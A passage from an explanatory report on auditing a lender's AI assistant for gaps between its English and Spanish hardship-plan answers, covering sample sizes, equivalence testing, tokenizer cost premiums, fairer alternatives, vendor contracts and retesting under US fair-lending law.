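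A lender worried about its Spanish results could manipulate the correction by adding 30 languages that hardly any customers use, which would tighten the limit for Spanish. The auditor can prevent this by naming the most important comparisons in advance and testing them separately. Spanish hardship questions should be one of them, since the number of other languages tested is irrelevant to a borrower suing over the Spanish service. The auditor can then screen the remaining languages with the correction applied and retest any that look bad on a fresh set of questions. Tagalog's result in the table is close enough to justify a second test.

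### How many questions are enough

The number of questions depends on the smallest gap the auditor needs to detect and on how often the two languages get different results. It also depends on the power she wants, which is the chance that the test will find a gap of that size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. For McNemar's test at the usual 5 percent level, the approximate number of pairs is:

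pairs = 7.84 × (share that disagree − gap²) ÷ gap²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. If 20 percent of pairs disagree, the formula gives these results:

| Gap to detect | Question pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 62 |
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 620 |
| 2 points | 3,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. ISD's 150 questions per language were about enough to detect a 10-point gap in a single product, but too few to detect a 5-point one. With either hypothetical split of GPT-5.5's results, a test of this size would detect a true gap of 7.3 points only about half the time, so the single-product result was likely to be inconclusive.

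A lender may not have 620 different hardship questions. If 100 questions cover nearly everything borrowers ask, the auditor can ask each one many times and describe the assistant's performance on those 100 quite precisely, but she can't claim to have measured how it would handle other questions. The number of questions needed also rises if many are close variations of one another, because similar questions, like the answers of the six chatbots, provide less evidence than their number suggests.

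The auditor should choose the number of pairs in advance and keep to it. If she checks the results after every 50 pairs and stops as soon as they become significant, she is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real gap.

### Showing that two languages are close enough

A non-significant result means only that the test failed to rule out chance, not that the assistant's quality is equal across languages. A small test will often fail to rule out chance even when the gap is large, so a lender that wanted a clean report could test with very few questions.

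An equivalence test reverses the burden. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap she would accept, and then calculates the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. She concludes that the languages are at parity only if the whole range lies within the margin. The standard version uses a 90 percent range, because it combines two tests at 5 percent each: one to rule out Spanish being worse by more than the margin, and the other to rule out its being better by more than the margin. With paired questions, the range is approximately:

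gap ± 1.645 × √[(share that disagree − gap²) ÷ pairs]

The three tests below are invented and use a margin of 5 points.

| Pairs | Only English complete | Only Spanish complete | Gap | 90% range | Statistically significant? | Parity shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 4 points | −5 to 13 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 85 | 75 | 1 point | −1 to 3 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 190 | 130 | 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | Yes | Yes |

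The test with 50 pairs is nearly useless, since the Spanish service could be anywhere from slightly better to 13 points worse. The test with 1,000 pairs supports parity. In the test with 2,000 pairs, the Spanish answers are almost certainly worse, but by less than the lender's 5-point limit. Whether that gap is acceptable depends entirely on whether the limit was sensible.

For GPT-5.5, Split A would give a range of about 2 to 12.5 points. Spanish would look worse, but the auditor couldn't say whether the gap was within the 5-point margin. She should report the result as unresolved and plan a larger test with a fixed number of new questions.

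If the lender cares only about whether Spanish is worse, it can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that side of the margin and needs fewer questions. If 20 percent of pairs disagree and there is no true gap, the auditor needs about 500 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing that Spanish isn't more than 5 points worse, compared with about 690 for the two-sided test.

The margin should depend on how much harm a gap would do. The lender in the earlier example gets 8,000 hardship questions a year in Spanish, so each percentage point of gap means 80 more incomplete answers. A 5-point margin would accept up to 400 more a year, which is hard to defend if many of those borrowers would lose their plans but might be fine for questions about opening hours. The lender could reasonably choose 2 points for hardship plans, and should record its reasons before seeing any results.

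A two-sided test with a 2-point margin would need about 4,300 pairs if 20 percent of them disagreed, but only about 430 if 2 percent did. A lender that makes its answers more consistent in both languages would therefore find parity easier to achieve and would need fewer pairs to prove it.

No US statute sets an acceptable margin for language gaps, so passing the lender's own test isn't a legal defence in itself. A judge could decide that a 2-point gap is too large when it leaves 160 people a year without a complete answer about how to keep their homes. But a lender that chose its margin in advance, justified it by the harm a gap would cause, and tested enough questions to detect a larger gap would have much better evidence than a lender that could say only that its gap wasn't statistically significant.

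## Justifying a gap and finding a less discriminatory alternative

Suppose the matched test confirms that the lender's assistant gives complete answers to 90 percent of English hardship questions and 75 percent of Spanish ones. The lender can still defend the assistant by showing that it serves a legitimate need, but it may lose if another practice would serve that need with less harm to Spanish speakers. The lender will probably argue that Spanish is harder, that good Spanish text is scarce, that repairs cost too much, or that the vendor built the model, and an auditor can check most of these claims.

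### Are some languages simply harder?

In their review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in model performance between languages come mainly from how developers build models. The gaps rarely come from features of the languages themselves, such as Finnish often using one long word where English uses several.

One cause of the gap is how tokenizers split words. A tokenizer trained mostly on English may cut a Finnish word in places unrelated to its meaning, so the same ending appears in many different fragments and the model learns it slowly. An early study of 21 languages found that models did worse in languages with more word forms. When later researchers split words at meaningful boundaries or gave each language an equivalent amount of text, the number of word forms mattered much less.

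Computers also need more bytes to store text in some scripts than in others. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, so a developer that gives each language the same number of bytes or tokens gives some languages less content. If Hindi needs 2.9 times as many tokens as English, a million tokens of Hindi contain about a third as much content as a million tokens of English. Training one model on very different languages can also make them interfere with each other.

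The survey doesn't show that every gap would disappear under equal conditions. Much of its evidence concerns how well models predict text, which Shani and colleagues call an imperfect guide to their performance in use, and the survey leaves out most social and conversational aspects of language. But the lender's defence is still weak for Spanish. Current Claude models score within 2 percent of their English results in Spanish on a standard exam, so the language itself poorly explains a gap of 15 points.

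### Scarce text

The scarcity of text in some languages is a better explanation for the gap. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then had other models judge how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, German averaged 0.88 and Guarani 0.31. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of a large web crawl.

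Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of the crawl, perhaps because the European Union pays for careful translations into all its official languages. The average for low-resource languages also rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over the study's roughly two years of model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scarce data therefore explains only part of the gap for a lender that runs an old model.

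The Spanish text that the lender's model lacks may be the lender's own. Spanish text from the internet won't include this lender's rule that proof of income is due before the fifteenth of the month, but the lender can write that rule in Spanish at any time.

### What the extra tokens cost

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens that several tokenizers need for the same news articles. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for every token in English.

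| Language | OpenAI | Meta Llama 3 | DeepSeek | Google Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 1.34 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 2.43 |

The OpenAI column is for the tokenizer behind GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. For that tokenizer, *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports 1.79 for Haitian Creole and 3.14 for Yoruba, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports only 2.37 for Yoruba in programming lessons, which kept many English terms. Câmara's 3.56 for Vietnamese looks like an artefact, since the figure for another tokenizer on the same text was only 1.47. An auditor should count tokens in the lender's own documents.

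Tokens per word, another common measure, can understate the difference. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports averages of 1.46 tokens per word in Spanish and 1.23 in English, a ratio of 1.19. A Spanish translation usually also has more words than the English text, which increases the difference in total tokens.

To turn tokens into money, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, priced an imaginary support bot. Each English conversation uses 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. At GPT-4o's November 2026 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

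English conversation = 800 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 + 400 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.006

Spanish conversation = $0.006 × 1.26 = $0.0076

For 100,000 conversations a month, the bot would cost $600 in English and about $1,090 in Marathi, an Indian language with a ratio of 1.82. The lender's 8,000 Spanish hardship questions a year would cost about $60, compared with $48 in English. Even if the assistant also read 10,000 tokens of documents for every question, the Spanish surcharge would rise only from $12 to about $64 a year. A court would probably not accept that surcharge as a reason for leaving out a step.

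The surcharge can be serious for a large service, especially with long conversations. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for requests above 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, software sent the whole conversation again at every turn. The French version passed the limit at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

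Switching models can save far more than cutting service. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares OpenAI's tokenizer with that of Google's Gemma 4 on languages in the Ethiopic script, such as Amharic. For each token needed in English, OpenAI's tokenizer uses 7.36 and Gemma 4's uses 2.47. Gemma 4 also charges less per input token ($0.39 per million instead of $2.50), so the same input text costs about one-nineteenth as much. An auditor should measure the two effects separately, because a model with a low price per token can still use many more tokens for the language than for English.

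Suppose the lender caps every answer at 300 tokens to save money. Five steps that take 280 tokens in English take about 353 in Spanish, so the Spanish answer ends before the last step. Raising the Spanish cap to 380 would cost the lender a few dollars a year at most.

### How lenders search for a fairer system

Fair-lending teams developed their method of searching for less discriminatory alternatives for use in credit scoring. A lender trains many versions of its scoring model, dropping inputs or changing settings, and measures how accurately each predicts repayment and how much approval rates differ between groups. The search often succeeds because quite different models can be almost equally accurate.

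The law is vague about how much accuracy or money a lender must give up to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes several official versions of the standard. HUD refused to require that an alternative in housing be "equally effective". The Federal Housing Finance Agency suggested that "comparably" effective was enough and that lenders might have to bear minimal costs. Credit regulators used at least three different wordings. When the CFPB investigated Honda's and Toyota's finance companies over car dealers' interest-rate markups, it identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the companies' revenue. These positions predate the 2026 changes to federal law, so they are better evidence of good practice than of what a federal agency would require today.

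*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that lenders have their own working rules for deciding whether an alternative model performs well enough. Some accept an alternative if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's. Others accept a difference small enough to be due to chance, or any model that outperforms an earlier version they were once content to use.

Fixing an assistant that omits steps in Spanish improves its overall quality, whereas a fairer scoring model may predict repayment slightly less well. The lender now gives complete answers to 87.5 percent of all its hardship questions, and raising Spanish to the English level would lift that to 90 percent. The lender therefore has no accuracy-based reason to refuse the change, and mostly has to weigh the benefit against money and waiting time.

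### A stronger model

The simplest candidate is a better model. It helps most in low-resource languages, as the Claude scores for Yoruba showed, but it may do little in Spanish if the fault is in the lender's documents. Letting a model reason before it answers can also help. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.05.

Price is an unreliable guide to quality. More expensive configurations generally translated better, but the most expensive one in the translation test scored only 0.56, near the middle of those tested. Reasoning also made some models worse at spotting grammatical errors, so a lender that plans to have a second model proofread its Spanish answers needs to test that model separately.

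The lender could buy the stronger model only for customers who use Spanish, or for everyone. Buying it for everyone costs more, but it avoids another decision based on language and improves the English answers too.

### Translating into English and back

Many models reason best in English, so the lender could translate the borrower's question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This can work well when a model has very little ability in a language. *BYOL* (2026) reports gains of 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 11.5 percent for GPT-5 when exam questions in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, were first put through a dedicated translation program.

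Translation can also lose details that the answer depends on. In an example from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a model took "two letters to each of them" to mean two letters in total, and got the sum wrong. A borrower who has to send two pay slips from each of her two jobs could lose her plan through the same mistake.

The last step is especially prone to error, because the program that translates the answer back usually isn't given the question. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Malay question about the first food people eat when they break the Ramadan fast. The English answer was "dates", and the program translated it as calendar dates. The paper's solution was to give the program the original question, its English translation and the English reasoning as well. In 300 comparisons of written answers, a model acting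 as judge preferred the version with this context 36 percent of the time and the version without it 16 percent, with ties in the rest. Most of the benefit came from including the original question.

The remedy can reduce accuracy, as it did for GPT-4o-mini, which lost 3.7 points on one multiple-choice test. Mazumder and colleagues tested only small or old models, and the weaker ones generally gained more, so a lender using a leading model would probably see a smaller improvement.

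Two other results help in deciding what to translate. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) reports that four leading models translated medical text about as faithfully into low-resource languages as into widely used ones. Burkert and colleagues found a steep decline, but they deliberately chose difficult sentences, and models did worst when the meaning was implied. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) also found that some models fail on informal text. One large Qwen model scored 73.8 overall but 45.0 on informal writing, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.2 and 80.3.

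Translating a hardship guide once and having a person check it is safer than translating every conversation, because the guide is explicit and formal, while a worried borrower's messages are often indirect and informal. A hospital that translates each answer is also subject to the federal rule on human review of machine translation.

### Official pages in the borrower's language

If the assistant looks things up before answering, it needs a Spanish page to find, and the lender has to check that it opens the page.

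Giving a model the right page isn't enough if it reads the language poorly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two open models on factual claims, supplying the correct evidence for each. The Llama model judged 80 percent of the claims correctly in English but only 18 percent in Romanian. Translating the Romanian into English raised that to 51 percent. Translation raised the Qwen model's score only from 34 to 43 percent.

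A leading model would probably do much better in Spanish than these models did in Romanian. Still, the lender should test whether the model answers Spanish questions better when given the English page instead of the Spanish one. If it does, the lender can supply both pages.

### Extra training and worked examples

Extra training can work very well on a narrow task. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes open models that, after further training, could compete with Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at translating up to 46 languages.

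Training is less suitable for teaching an assistant the lender's rules. Câmara cites research showing that models learn new facts slowly through training and make up more answers as they learn them. The rules the assistant learned would also be out of date as soon as the plan changed. The lender should keep the facts in the guide and use training, if at all, for habits such as listing every required document.

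Putting worked examples in the model's instructions is a cheaper way to change how it answers. Ovcharov gave seven models a few examples of how to sort news articles by topic and tested them in four Slavic languages. One model improved by an average of 10.5 percentage points and another got 8.4 points worse, and each changed in the same direction in all four languages. Adding two good Spanish answers to the instructions takes an hour, but the lender has to test whether its own model benefits.

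### Handing over to bilingual staff

The lender could bring back some of the bilingual staff it replaced. Published measurements of how well assistants hand over conversations in different languages seem to be lacking, so the lender will need to make its own.

Suppose a new Spanish guide has raised the share of complete answers to 86 percent. The assistant then passes 15 of every 100 Spanish conversations to staff, including 7 of the 14 it would not have answered completely and 8 that it would have. It answers 78 of the remaining 85 completely. If staff answer 14 of their 15 completely, the total rises to 92 percent. Staff time for 1,200 such conversations a year, at eight minutes each and $30 an hour, would cost $4,800.

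The result depends on which conversations go to staff. A model that doesn't detect a missing step can't be relied on to refer the conversation, so it's safer to choose by subject, such as any question about a deadline or the loss of a plan. The auditor should also grade the staff's answers and record waiting times, because even a complete answer may be too late after two days on a callback list.

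### Comparing the candidates

The auditor can now compare the candidates. The figures are invented, and a real lender would take them from its matched test. Each cost is in addition to that of the current assistant.

| Candidate | English complete | Spanish complete | Incomplete Spanish answers a year | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 90% | 75% | 2,000 | $0 |
| Translation into English and back | 90% | 82% | 1,440 | $100 |
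| Spanish guide | 90% | 86% | 1,120 | $2,000 |
| Spanish guide and a stronger model for everyone | 93% | 91% | 720 | $6,000 |
| Spanish guide and handover to staff | 90% | 92% | 640 | $6,800 |
| Worse answers in English | 76% | 75% | 2,000 | $0 |

The Spanish guide alone prevents 880 incomplete answers for about $2.30 each, so a lender that has never written one will struggle to justify its current assistant. Either a stronger model or staff would be a reasonable choice. Staff leave slightly fewer Spanish answers incomplete, but the stronger model also gives 1,200 more English speakers a complete answer. If the lender adopts only the guide, it should be able to explain why it accepted about 400 more incomplete answers to save $4,000 a year.

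### The vendor, the contract and the records

Finally, the lender might try to excuse the gap by saying that another company built the model. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights has rules that require a business using a vendor's system to take "reasonable steps," but it doesn't list those steps. For an assistant, they would probably include asking the vendor for results by language, testing the finished service before launch and acting on the test results.

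The contract determines whether the lender can do this. It should name the exact model, require notice before the vendor changes it, and let the lender keep the old version while it tests the new one. The lender also needs permission to run its own tests and show the results to a regulator. A vendor may refuse some of these terms, especially to a small customer, in which case the lender should record the refusal and consider another supplier.

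Good records can also help a business prove that no fairer alternative existed. For home loans, New Jersey lets a business show this by identifying the options it considered and explaining how and why it chose one. A dated version of the table above, with the test results behind it, would do this well and would be much more convincing than a table made after the complaint arrived.

A warning can reduce harm while the lender works on a fix. It should appear in Spanish, next to the answer, and tell the borrower what to do: "This list may be incomplete. Check the full list here or call this number to speak to someone in Spanish." An English line saying that AI can make mistakes is nearly useless to her. Even a good warning leaves the checking to the borrower, so it's a weak substitute for a Spanish guide that costs $2,000.

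### Retesting after each update

A parity result applies only to the version the auditor tested. The lender should retest when the vendor changes the model or filter, and when the lender changes its instructions, documents or plan rules. Câmara adds that the same model can behave differently when a customer reaches it by another route, because much of its protection comes from separate filters. The lender should therefore also retest when it moves to a new hosting company.

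The auditor should keep a fixed set of question pairs for this purpose, perhaps 150, and add new ones each time in case the lender has tuned the assistant to the old ones. She should compare the new Spanish answers with both the new English answers and the old Spanish ones. Suppose an update raises the share of complete answers in English from 90 to 95 percent while the Spanish share stays at 86. The gap grows from 4 points to 9, although no Spanish speaker gets a worse answer than before. If the Spanish share instead fell to 81 and the English share stayed at 90, the gap would be the same, but 400 more people a year would get incomplete answers.

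A translation test is a quick check for a language without graders. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compares 14 small and medium-sized models on nine benchmarks and reports that translation quality predicts their other results well, with typical correlations of around 0.9 for one model. A sudden drop in Yoruba translation quality after an update would be a good reason to send Yoruba speakers to an interpreter until someone investigates. But the test can't reveal a missing document or a badly translated guide.

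### When a firm would rather withdraw the language

A firm that can be sued for a bad Spanish assistant but not for a missing one can avoid liability by dropping Spanish. If the lender did this, 6,000 people a year who now get complete answers would lose them. Even if half of them could manage in English, a law meant to protect them would have left 3,000 people worse off. This is a serious objection because most US businesses have no duty to offer Spanish, and California's Unruh Act expressly leaves them free not to.

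Some services can't simply withdraw an assistant in one language. A hospital owes meaningful access to each patient with limited English, so it would have to replace a Spanish assistant with something at least as useful. Under New Jersey's rules, a school that sends notices to parents only in English, or a prison with no language-assistance policy, may cause a disparate impact. The rules also list "refusing to provide" information among the home-loan practices that a borrower can challenge. A mortgage lender in New Jersey that withdrew its Spanish information could therefore face a new claim over the withdrawal, though no court seems to have decided such a case.

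If the lender drops Spanish after learning that a repair would cost $2,000, a judge may also wonder whether cost was the real reason. The borrower would still have to prove intent to discriminate, and a lender that also dropped Polish and Korean would have a fairly good answer.

Making English worse is easier to rule out. A less discriminatory alternative has to reduce the harm to the protected group, and the last row of the table still leaves 2,000 Spanish answers incomplete. It narrows the gap to one point only by adding 5,600 incomplete English answers. Serval produced a similar effect when he trained a tokenizer entirely on French. French needed only about three-quarters as many tokens as English, partly because the tokenizer handled English so inefficiently. A later version of his own tokenizer had a slightly worse ratio than the first (1.20 instead of 1.18) but needed fewer tokens in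 both languages.

A minimum score for every language guards against closing the gap by making the English answers worse. Suppose the lender requires at least 90 percent of answers to be complete in every language, and a gap of no more than 2 points between languages. The stronger model and the handover to staff both meet these requirements. Making the English answers worse meets the limit on the gap but fails the 90 percent minimum.

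Few firms would deliberately make their English service worse, but a cautious lawyer might well advise a firm to delay an English improvement until the Spanish service catches up. Delaying the update that raises English from 90 to 95 percent would deny 2,000 English speakers a year a complete answer without helping anyone who writes in Spanish. It would be better to release the update, set a date for the Spanish repair and send Spanish hardship questions to staff in the meantime.

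The objection still largely holds for languages with a moderate number of speakers. If an interpreter's call costs $15, the lender can handle its 60 Yoruba enquiries for $900 a year and doesn't need a Yoruba assistant. Spanish has enough speakers to justify a proper repair. For Haitian Creole, with 500 enquiries, calls would cost $7,500 a year, and a guide with regular testing might cost about as much. A lender with no duty to serve those customers may prefer to spend nothing. A court could reduce the incentive to withdraw service by giving real weight to honest warnings, a prompt handover and a record of repairs, even where some gap remains.
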